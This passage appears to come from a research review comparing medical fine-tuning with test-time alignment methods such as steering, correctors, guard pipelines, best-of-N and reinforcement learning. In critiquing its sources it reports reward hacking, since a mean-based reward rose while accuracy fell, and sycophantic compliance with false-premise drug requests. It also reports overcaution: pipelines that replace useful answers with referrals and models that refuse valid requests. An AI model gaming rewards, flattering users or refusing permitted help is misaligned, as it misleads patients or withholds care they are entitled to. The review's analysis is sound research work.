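Three reviewers with research experience in AI for healthcare compared 18 pairs of answers from three records without knowing which model had written each answer. They agreed on every pair, but Tripathi and colleagues do not state how often they chose the steered answer. The AI judge from the main experiment made the same 18 choices, which suggests that its verdicts are reliable in clear cases. However, the judge gave its highest confidence rating in 94% of the cases, while the reviewers' average reached that level in 17%, so an operator could not use the judge's confidence to find answers that need a human check.

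### Does steering make medical fine-tuning unnecessary?

Ray, Kashyap and colleagues (2026), in *Do Clinical Question Answering Systems Really Need Specialised Medical Fine Tuning?*, argue that hospitals and companies put too much trust in specialised medical models. Their alternative, MEDASSESS-X, adds a steering vector to any model whose activations the operator can access. A small classifier chooses between three vectors, for triage, medical literature and advice to patients. Each vector is the average difference between activations on correct and incorrect answers to medical questions, calculated from 200 examples.

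| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with steering | Safety error | Safety error with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| BioGPT (medical) | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| BioBERT (medical) | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| PubMedBERT (medical) | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.09 |

The gains are consistent, but the test contained no dialogue. The model had to judge 216 statements, such as "Insulin is produced in the pancreas", as true or false. A "safety error" is a wrong answer to a safety-critical statement, not harmful advice. Five percentage points of accuracy amount to about 11 statements.

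The method's equations also suggest a much simpler explanation for the gains. They add the vector to the activation h immediately before the output layer. Suppose that layer's weights for the words "True" and "False" are w_T and w_F. The unsteered model answers "true" when the gap between their scores,

(w_T − w_F) · h

is above zero. Replacing h with h + αv changes the gap to

(w_T − w_F) · h + α (w_T − w_F) · v

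The second term does not contain h, so it is the same number, b, for every statement that gets the same vector. Steering therefore only moves the threshold, and the steered model answers "true" whenever the original gap is above −b.

Suppose three true statements have gaps of 2.0, 0.5 and −0.3, and two false ones have gaps of −0.6 and −1.5. The unsteered model gets four right and wrongly rejects the true statement at −0.3. Adding b = 0.4 to every gap raises that one to 0.1 and the nearest false one to −0.2, so the model gets all five right. Its ranking of the statements has not changed, and a developer could get the same result by moving the cut-off from 0 to −0.4. Using three vectors is therefore equivalent to using three cut-offs. If another false statement had a gap of −0.2, no value of b could make the model judge both it and the true statement at −0.3 correctly.

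Two of Ray and colleagues' results fit this explanation. First, random vectors raised average accuracy only from 0.78 to 0.79. A random direction is usually almost perpendicular to w_T − w_F, which would make b close to zero. Second, accuracy peaked at α = 1 and fell slightly at 1.5, as it would if the threshold had moved too far. But the team took the activations for its vectors from the second-to-last layer. If it also added the vectors there, the last layer could respond differently to different statements, and the argument would hold only approximately. Comparing MEDASSESS-X with a tuned cut-off would show whether the explanation is correct.

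The results also give little support to the claim that medical fine-tuning is unnecessary. The three medical models date from 2020 to 2022, and two of them, BioBERT and PubMedBERT, classify text and cannot hold a conversation. Yet PubMedBERT beat the much newer Gemma-3-27B before steering, and the steered PubMedBERT had the best score of all. The steering also used hundreds of labelled medical examples. A fairer test would fine-tune Gemma on those same examples, or compare Gemma with MedGemma. In Manoranjan and colleagues' experiment, MedGemma was more accurate than Gemma at the start and harder to sway.

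The response-time figures also need correcting. Ray and colleagues report that steering adds 7–9% to the response time, but they list the steered models as faster. For Gemma, they give 52.0 milliseconds per question with steering and 56.5 without. The labels are probably swapped.

### A trained corrector for medical answers

*Med-Aligner empowers LLM medical applications for complex medical scenarios* (Meng, Ji and colleagues, 2025) introduces a medical version of Aligner, the separate corrector that also works with closed models. Med-Aligner has 2 billion parameters, and the team says it can run on a smartphone. It learned the difference between preferred and rejected answers from 267,524 anonymised medical records covering 4,353 diseases in 21 hospital departments. Physicians and data scientists checked the preference labels and agreed on 90% of them.

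Meng and colleagues added the corrector to eight models, including GPT-4, several versions of Llama and two medical models. The table shows the average gains.

| Quality | Test set | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Medical-Chatbot | 41.3% |
| Helpfulness | Medical Meadow | 30.3% |
| Helpfulness | MedQuAD | 27.3% |
| Harmlessness | BeaverTails | 10.9% |
| Harmlessness | HarmfulQA | 16.6% |

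The gains varied widely between models. The largest was 75%, for the medical model Palmyra-20B on Medical-Chatbot. Honesty hardly changed, with a median gain of 1.7%. GPT-4's honesty score rose by only 0.1%, but its harmlessness score rose by about 27% on both test sets, even though OpenAI had already trained it with human feedback.

These scores show how highly reward and cost models rated the corrected answers. The two harmlessness sets contain mostly general harmful requests, so a good score on them does not show that the corrector would add a missing warning sign to the headache answer. Meng and colleagues compared corrected answers only with uncorrected ones. They did not fine-tune any of the open models on the same records, so the experiment cannot show whether a corrector is better than fine-tuning. They acknowledge that they relied on offline data and that Med-Aligner still needs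 clinical trials.

### Checking answers before patients see them

CareGuardAI surrounds a frozen model with several others that check its work. Nasarian, Neog and colleagues (2026), in *CareGuardAI*, used GPT-4o-mini to write the answers and two small open models for the other jobs. Each question goes through these steps:

1. A controller, based on Phi-3.5, sorts the question into one of six risk categories, such as requests for a prescription. It looks for signs of vulnerability, such as pregnancy.
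2. If important facts are missing, the controller asks the patient multiple-choice questions about them.
3. The controller gives GPT-4o-mini instructions that suit the category, such as "do not prescribe".
4. Two evaluators, both based on Llama 3.1 8B, rate the answer from 1 to 5, one for clinical risk and the other for hallucination.
5. The system releases the answer if both ratings are 2 or lower. Otherwise GPT-4o-mini revises it, up to three times, and if that fails the patient gets only advice to see a professional.

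The second step deals with patients leaving out important facts, a problem the other methods here do not address. The whole process takes about 13.8 seconds per question. The table shows the share of answers that met both limits.

| Benchmark | GPT-4o-mini alone | CareGuardAI |
|---|---|---|
| PatientSafeBench, 466 questions | 84.5% | 98.7% |
| MedSafetyBench, 450 questions | 86.7% | 99.8% |
| MedHallu, 200 questions | 60% | 99.5% |

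These percentages are less impressive than they look because CareGuardAI uses the same evaluators and threshold to release answers and to measure success. It revises or blocks any answer that the evaluators rate above 2, and the table counts the answers that they rate 2 or below. The hallucination evaluator is also weak. In a separate test, it had an AUROC of 0.77 at telling true medical answers from invented ones, and Nasarian and colleagues found that it tended to miss plausible errors, which patients are least likely to notice.

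Almost all the benefit seems to come from the controller's instructions. On PatientSafeBench, the instructions alone cut the rate of unsafe advice from 19.7% to 2.8%, and from 57.7% to 11.3% for prescription requests. At most about 1% of answers needed revision on any benchmark. For these questions, CareGuardAI therefore works mainly by choosing a good prompt. The results do not show how much the screening questions contributed.

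The system also treats more cautious answers as safer. In one example, someone who is six months pregnant asks about taking aspirin. The answer from GPT-4o-mini alone was to ask a healthcare provider, with the added information that doctors may recommend low doses for women at risk of pre-eclampsia and that regular or high doses are usually not advised. The evaluators rated this answer 4 for clinical risk. CareGuardAI's answer, which is harder to misuse but less informative, was that aspirin is sometimes used and can carry risks, followed by a referral to an obstetrician or midwife.

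Nasarian and colleagues acknowledge that CareGuardAI may refer people with low-risk questions to a doctor. The fine-tuned Meditron model failed by withholding useful answers to harmless questions, but they did not measure how often CareGuardAI does this. They also did not compare CareGuardAI with a fine-tuned model.

### Why there are no trials of best-of-N in consultations

The other families of test-time methods have even less evidence. Some studies sample many consultations for the same case, but they do so to train or assess a model rather than to choose among them for a patient. *Note2Chat* (2026) generates 15 simulated dialogues per patient, scores them for thorough questioning, brevity and a correct diagnosis, and turns the scores into 11,403 preference pairs for DPO. *ATPO* (2026) explores a tree of possible dialogues to train the model.

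Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, come closest to measuring what best-of-N could achieve. In their simulated tasks, a model must request medical findings one at a time and then choose an action, such as emergency treatment. Before reinforcement learning, they sample 12 attempts at each case and record whether any does nearly as well as the best possible strategy. The share of cases with such an attempt is roughly the most that best-of-12 could achieve with a perfect scorer. This share measures coverage, and Murphy and Saenz warn against reading it as the reliability of a single consultation.

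Selection is difficult in a real consultation because a system cannot hold 12 conversations with the same patient and keep the best. It could sample several replies at each turn, but it would have to judge each question before knowing how the patient would answer. This is like scoring an unfinished answer, but harder because the patient supplies part of the text. *Note2Chat* avoids the problem by scoring finished dialogues against the patient's medical notes, but a chatbot would not have those notes for a new patient.

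Prompting is easier to try, but the results are mixed. When *ATPO* prompted a model to ask questions first, the model was less accurate than when it answered in a single turn. Supervised fine-tuning then proved crucial for getting models to seek information over several turns. Murphy and Saenz describe a more successful system, MAI-DxO, which guides a frozen model through a diagnosis by organising its hypotheses and choice of tests. It made diagnosis more efficient on a benchmark of sequential cases. *Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, 2026) condenses the physicians' criteria behind part of HealthBench into 29 general principles and adds the relevant ones to the prompt. It reports better answers without further training, but HealthBench does not test whole consultations.

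Even if a test-time method could choose among whole consultations, the choice of reward would matter. Murphy and Saenz deduct 0.03 for each question. If the right action is worth 0.90, a model that chooses it after three useful questions scores 0.81, while one that guesses it after a single question scores 0.87. Best-of-N would therefore return the lucky guess. Models trained by reinforcement learning with this reward often stopped asking questions too early, and Murphy and Saenz got better results by also rewarding questions that reduced uncertainty about the patient's condition. A test-time system could use the same idea to choose its next question, but it would need the probability of each condition after each possible answer. The simulator can calculate those probabilities exactly, but a chatbot talking to a real patient would have to estimate them.

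## Which approach does better on medical tasks when both are tested?

The best results on medical exam questions come from combining the two approaches, using a medically tuned model that also spends extra computation on each answer. When researchers used the same reward model to train models and to select among their answers, training did better for every model except the smallest. However, doctors' preferences did not follow accuracy. No published test appears to compare the two approaches in full conversations with patients.

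### Extra reasoning, with and without medical tuning

Google's MedGemma is its general Gemma 3 model after further training on medical data, so a gap between two versions of the same size reflects that training. Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula (2026), in *The economics of accuracy for medical reasoning with large language models*, gave both families the same questions and four ways to answer them:

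1. Answer directly.
2. Write out the reasoning first.
3. Do that five times and take a majority vote.
4. Keep reasoning up to a minimum length. If the model stops early, the system returns its reasoning with an instruction to check the logic and consider alternatives.

None of these needs a reward model, and all work through a text interface. The table shows accuracy for the 27-billion-parameter models on MIRAGE, a set of 7,663 multiple-choice questions, with a margin of error of 1.2 points.

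| How the model answers | Gemma 3 | MedGemma | Benefit of tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly | 55.3% | 59.9% | 4.6 |
| After reasoning once | 58.4% | 61.7% | 3.3 |
| By a vote of five | 61.2% | 76.9% | 15.7 |
| After at least 128 tokens of reasoning | 62.1% | 58.1% | −4.0 |
| After at least 1,024 tokens of reasoning | 66.8% | 80.1% | 13.3 |

Voting and tuning complemented each other on this test, because using both raised the score by more than the sum of their separate gains. Voting alone gained 5.9 points over Gemma's direct answers, and tuning alone gained 4.6. Adding both gains to the direct-answer score would give 65.8%, but the two methods together reached 76.9%.

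A likely reason is that voting only corrects mistakes that vary between attempts. If a model has a 60% chance of answering each two-option question correctly, a majority vote of five answers is right 68% of the time. If it is instead always right on 60% of the questions and always wrong on the rest, voting leaves its accuracy at 60%. MedGemma and Gemma were only 3.3 points apart on single reasoned answers, so MedGemma probably answered many questions correctly on only some attempts. The comparison is slightly inexact because the voting runs used a higher sampling temperature.

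The gain from longer reasoning also calls for caution, because the rise from 58.1% to 80.1% is measured from the shortest reasoning budget, which did slightly worse than no reasoning. Compared with MedGemma's direct answers, the gain is 20.2 points.

The pattern held for the large models on 655 questions from Israeli specialist board exams, which the models are less likely to have seen in training. MedGemma and Gemma tied at 48.1% when they answered directly, but with the longest reasoning MedGemma scored 60.3% and Gemma 51.0%. The pattern did not hold for the 4-billion-parameter models, where Gemma's best score was 52.5% and MedGemma's was 43.2%. Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula suggest that tuning may have made the small model prone to confident, formulaic answers that further reasoning reinforced, but they have not tested this. No combination reached the exam's pass mark of 65%.

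### When the answer is already in the text

The results changed when the models could read the relevant research abstract before answering. On PubMedQA, a set of 1,000 questions about such abstracts, forcing 1,024 tokens of reasoning lowered each model's score by 7 to 13 points compared with its best setting. MedGemma 27B's score fell from 77.4% to 70.1%.

In MedGemma 4B, 13.2% of initially correct answers became wrong as the reasoning continued, compared with 1.8% for MedGemma 27B on MIRAGE without any supporting text. The instruction to consider alternatives may have caused some of these reversals, although the same instruction improved accuracy when there was no abstract.

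With the abstract provided, tuning and voting also stopped complementing each other. Tuning alone raised the large model's accuracy from 60.0% to 74.7%, voting alone raised it to 70.1%, and both together raised it to 75.2%, so either one alone gave most of the combined gain. A patient's chatbot falls between these cases, since the patient supplies the symptoms but interpreting them depends on the model's medical knowledge.

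Unlike tuning alone, voting gives a rough measure of confidence. All five answers agreed in 15.3% of the cases where the vote was right and in 0.7% of those where it was wrong. A hospital could send questions with divided votes to a clinician.

Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula estimate that tuning adds $0.0013 per question if an organisation spreads the cost over 20 million questions a year. That is about nine times their estimate for a five-answer vote with the large model. But MedGemma's weights are open, so a hospital that downloads the model does not pay for its training.

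All these figures measure whether the model picked the right option, so they are evidence about medical accuracy more than about alignment.

### Training on a reward or selecting with it

*Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers* (Fan, Pu and colleagues, 2026) made a more controlled comparison by giving both approaches the same reward. The reward came from Med-PRM, a process reward model that estimates the probability that each step of a written argument is correct. In the test-time version, a frozen model wrote 16 answers, and the system either returned the answer Med-PRM scored highest or took a vote weighted by the scores.

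In the training version, called PROSE, GRPO updated the weights on the test questions themselves, without seeing the correct answers. If p₁ to pₙ are the scores of an answer's steps, its reward is

r = min(p₁, …, pₙ)

An answer with no readable final choice gets zero. After training, the model answered each question 16 times, and the final answer was chosen by a plain vote, without a reward model.

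Using the minimum step score instead of the mean makes the reward harder to exploit. Suppose three steps score 0.95, 0.90 and 0.30. Their mean is 0.72, and adding five easy steps that score 0.95 raises it to 0.86 without fixing the bad step. The minimum stays at 0.30. When Fan and colleagues trained with the mean, the reward climbed to nearly 1.0 while accuracy fell below that of the untrained model. When they used the minimum, accuracy on the same exam questions rose by 8.5 points.

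The table gives average accuracy on four sets of medical multiple-choice questions. TTRL, the earlier kind of test-time reinforcement learning, rewards an answer for agreeing with the majority.

| Model | TTRL | Best-of-16 | Weighted vote | PROSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.3% | 70.0% | 69.8% | 74.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 72.4% | 71.5% | 72.5% | 76.7% |
| Qwen3 4B | 65.2% | 68.5% | 68.3% | 73.4% |
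| Qwen3 1.7B | 56.1% | 63.3% | 60.5% | 61.4% |

TTRL did poorly because multiple-choice questions have so few wrong answers. Suppose a model chooses the right option 30% of the time and one particular wrong option 45% of the time. The wrong option wins the vote, so TTRL rewards nearly half the samples for choosing it. If the model wrote its answers freely, its mistakes would differ from each other more often, so fewer would match the winning answer.

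Fan and colleagues confirmed this on competition mathematics problems by changing only the answer format. TTRL steadily improved accuracy when answers were free-form, but when the model chose from four options, accuracy rose and then collapsed. The format is therefore at least part of the cause, and a chatbot that writes open-ended replies would not necessarily have the same problem.

PROSE's lead over selection is good evidence that training can make better use of a reward, but the two had equal budgets only when answering. During training, PROSE sampled 32 answers to each question in each of ten passes, and Med-PRM scored all 320, compared with 16 per question for best-of-16. Fan and colleagues do not claim a net saving in computation, and the training is worthwhile only if people go on using the model. They also report selection scores as whole percentages and the others to one decimal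 place. This may be rounding, but it could also reflect a smaller test sample, which would make the lead less certain.

Some of the improvement carried over to questions outside the training set. Training Llama on one exam set raised its average single-answer accuracy by 9.4 points on a four-option version of the same exam, 6.6 points on diagnosis cases and 1.1 points on a different exam.

Best-of-16 selection still does better than training for the smallest model, which has 1.7 billion parameters. Training works only if the model can learn to reason well itself, which this one apparently could not do reliably. Selection needs just one good answer among the 16 samples and a reward model that scores it highest.

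Other results suggest that test-time reinforcement learning mostly brings out ability a model already has. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026), this method greatly improved Gemma and Qwen3 base models on clinical decisions, and two small Qwen3 models reached roughly the level of human doctors. The paper attributes the models' poor starting scores largely to unfamiliarity with the task. If that is right, some of MedGemma's advantage over Gemma may come from practice with medical questions rather than extra medical knowledge.

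### One set of principles, used both ways

Exam questions can't test whether an answer suits the person asking. *ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) worked with open-ended answers and used the same medical guidance for training and for revising answers at test time.

They collected 7,034 real medical questions, each with two answers from different models. Physicians chose the better answer, GPT-5.1 drafted criteria to explain each choice, and physicians corrected the drafts. The team then condensed the criteria into 119 principles, sorted by urgency, uncertainty, the user's expertise and the type of task. For the person with the headache, the relevant principles would call for targeted questions about warning signs and clear advice on when to seek urgent care.

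During training, GPT-5.1 turned the matching principles into a checklist for each question, and GRPO rewarded answers that satisfied it. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B on HealthBench Hard, the hardest part of HealthBench, and on a separate test of medical safety and ethics.

| Criteria used in training | HealthBench Hard | Safety and ethics |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 5.2 | 66.1 |
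| GPT-5.1's drafts | 21.2 | 85.3 |
| Drafts corrected by physicians | 22.9 | 81.7 |
| Principles, same questions | 24.4 | 80.7 |
| Principles, with 16,872 more questions | 27.2 | 87.2 |

The score of a larger Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters rose from 15.0 to 33.4 on HealthBench Hard. The smaller model's medical reasoning score rose much less, from 39.2 to 44.7, so training mainly changed what the model included in its answers.

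Surprisingly, the uncorrected drafts in the table account for 16.0 of the 17.7 points that the physician-corrected criteria gained on HealthBench Hard, and they scored higher on safety and ethics. The physicians' work took 632 hours and cost about $15,000.

To revise an answer at test time, the frozen model classifies the question, looks up the matching principles, writes its own checklist and revises its draft. This raised HealthBench Hard scores for all the models tested, but the gains levelled off after a few rounds. Lyu and colleagues show these gains only as curves and don't compare them with gains from training that uses the same resources. Their experiment therefore shows that the same principles work for both training and test-time revision, but not which works better.

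HealthBench also grades answers against physicians' checklists, so the test is close to what both methods were optimised for. People also agree less about which answer is better than a checklist suggests. The three physicians who judged each pair of answers all agreed on the better one in only 55% of cases, and individual physicians agreed with the original users' choices 60–64% of the time.

In a preliminary test, Lyu and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train Qwen3-4B to imitate answers that GPT-5.1 had written to satisfy HealthBench's criteria. The model's score rose from 41% to about 52% on the training questions but showed no lasting improvement on new ones.

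### When doctors judge the results

Doctors at a Chinese hospital judged supervised fine-tuning more favourably. *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) used 8,201 records of infertility treatment. A model had to diagnose each patient's problem and plan treatment from their history and test results, giving its reasoning in writing.

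The team first used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train an 8-billion-parameter medical model on 80% of the records. They then either trained it further with DPO or GRPO, or left its weights unchanged and put two treatment guidelines in the prompt. The table shows how often each version matched the hospital's decisions. The average covers the first three columns.

| Version | Infertility type | Treatment | Ovarian stimulation protocol | Average | At least one correct diagnosis |
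|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 92.6% | 73.8% | 63.7% | 76.7% | 87.5% |
| SFT with guidelines in the prompt | 90.8% | 74.8% | 59.4% | 75.0% | 87.2% |
| SFT, then DPO | 92.2% | 75.0% | 60.9% | 76.0% | 41.3% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 92.6% | 76.5% | 62.4% | 77.1% | 89.4% |

The averages are too close to rank the methods. The test set held about 820 cases, so GRPO's lead over SFT in choosing treatments is about 22 patients, and the team ran no significance tests on these scores. DPO's drop on diagnosis is much larger. Liu and colleagues suggest that DPO learns less from each pair of long answers because they share most of their text.

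The guidelines raised treatment accuracy by one point, but a score that counts every treatment equally fell from 49 to 33, so the model apparently did worse on rare treatments. The prompt also included an instruction to ignore the guidelines unless the model was unsure. Because this version started from the SFT model, the experiment tests whether guidelines add anything after fine-tuning, not whether they could replace it.

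Specialists then compared three plans for each of 100 cases without knowing where they came from. They preferred the SFT model's plan in 51.2% of comparisons, the GRPO model's in 26.2% and the hospital's original plan in 22.7%. The comparison did not include the version with guidelines in its prompt. The specialists also rated SFT about 0.1 points higher on a five-point scale for reasoning and feasibility, but found fewer fabricated or irrelevant details in GRPO's answers (15.0% against 18.6%).

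The gap may come from the reward, which was based only on four final decisions, so GRPO training did not encourage clear reasoning. SFT trained the model to imitate the reasoning directly. This fits the ProMedical study, where reward design mattered more than the choice between PPO and GRPO. Rewarding each step, as PROSE does, might narrow the gap, but it would require a model that can judge reasoning about infertility.

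The low score for the original plans is harder to interpret. If they came without the same kind of written explanation, that alone could have lowered their score. The study also did not follow any patients, so it cannot show which plan would have led to more pregnancies or fewer complications.

### Prompting against fine-tuning for sycophancy

The closest comparison on sycophancy is *When helpfulness backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025), which tested requests that rest on a false premise. It asked models to explain why a drug was safer than the same drug under another name, as in "Tell me why acetaminophen is safer than tylenol". GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complied with all 50 requests, even though they could match the names correctly.

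The models did much better when the prompt allowed them to refuse and reminded them to recall the facts first. GPT-4 and GPT-4o then refused 94% of the requests and gave the right reason. GPT-4o-mini refused 62%. Llama 3 8B refused far more often than before, but usually without explaining why.

The team then fine-tuned the two smaller models on 300 such requests and tested them without the extra instructions on 100 requests about cancer drugs. Refusals rose from 12% to 100% for GPT-4o-mini and from 30% to 99% for Llama. The training also carried over to false claims about singers, writers and places.

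Fine-tuning therefore looks better for small models, but the two tests used different drugs. The cancer questions were also somewhat easier, since the untuned GPT-4o-mini refused 12% of them and none of the earlier ones. More importantly, the training answers came from models that had received the improved prompt. Fine-tuning taught the models to behave without the prompt as they had behaved with it, so the prompt contributed to both results.

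Fine-tuning also made the models more likely to refuse valid requests. GPT-4o-mini answered 15 of 20 and Llama answered 12 of 20. Chen and colleagues consider this an acceptable balance because the models explained their refusals. The rates are uncertain with so few requests, but refusing a quarter or more of valid requests would be a serious fault in a medical chatbot.

These tests used single requests, so they didn't measure how models respond when patients push back. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) reports that medical sycophancy is nearly three times more common when users challenge an answer than when their first message contains the false claim. The rate also varies more between medical questions than between models, so it is risky to compare a prompt tested on one set of questions with training tested on another.

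### What patients actually write

Only one of these comparisons used messages from real patients, and it compared two kinds of fine-tuning. In *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine*, Savage, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained two small models to decide whether a physician or a medical assistant should respond to messages sent to Stanford clinics, and whether each message was urgent.

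For choosing the responder, SFT barely changed Llama 3 8B's F1 score, from 0.55 to 0.58, while adding DPO raised it to 0.74. Mistral 7B improved similarly. For judging urgency, DPO raised Llama's score from 0.79 after SFT to 0.91, but Mistral's did not improve. DPO worked much better here than on the infertility diagnoses, perhaps because each answer was a short label and the preferred and rejected versions differed in the part that made the answer right or wrong. Across all the study's tasks, DPO took two to four times as many GPU-hours as SFT. Sorting messages is a useful skill for a medical assistant, but these two tasks did not test whether the models could write replies.

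The multi-turn studies each cover only one side of the comparison. Manoranjan and colleagues found that MedGemma 27B gave in to simulated patients less often than Gemma 27B, but they added no test-time method to either. The researchers who developed gated steering tested it on both families, but they used a 4-billion-parameter MedGemma and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma, so the effects of size and tuning cannot be separated. Ray and colleagues tested steering on single statements. A direct test would run Gemma and MedGemma models of the same size through Manoranjan and colleagues' conversations, including those in which the patient is right. It would test each model with and without a prompt or steering vector to reduce sycophancy.
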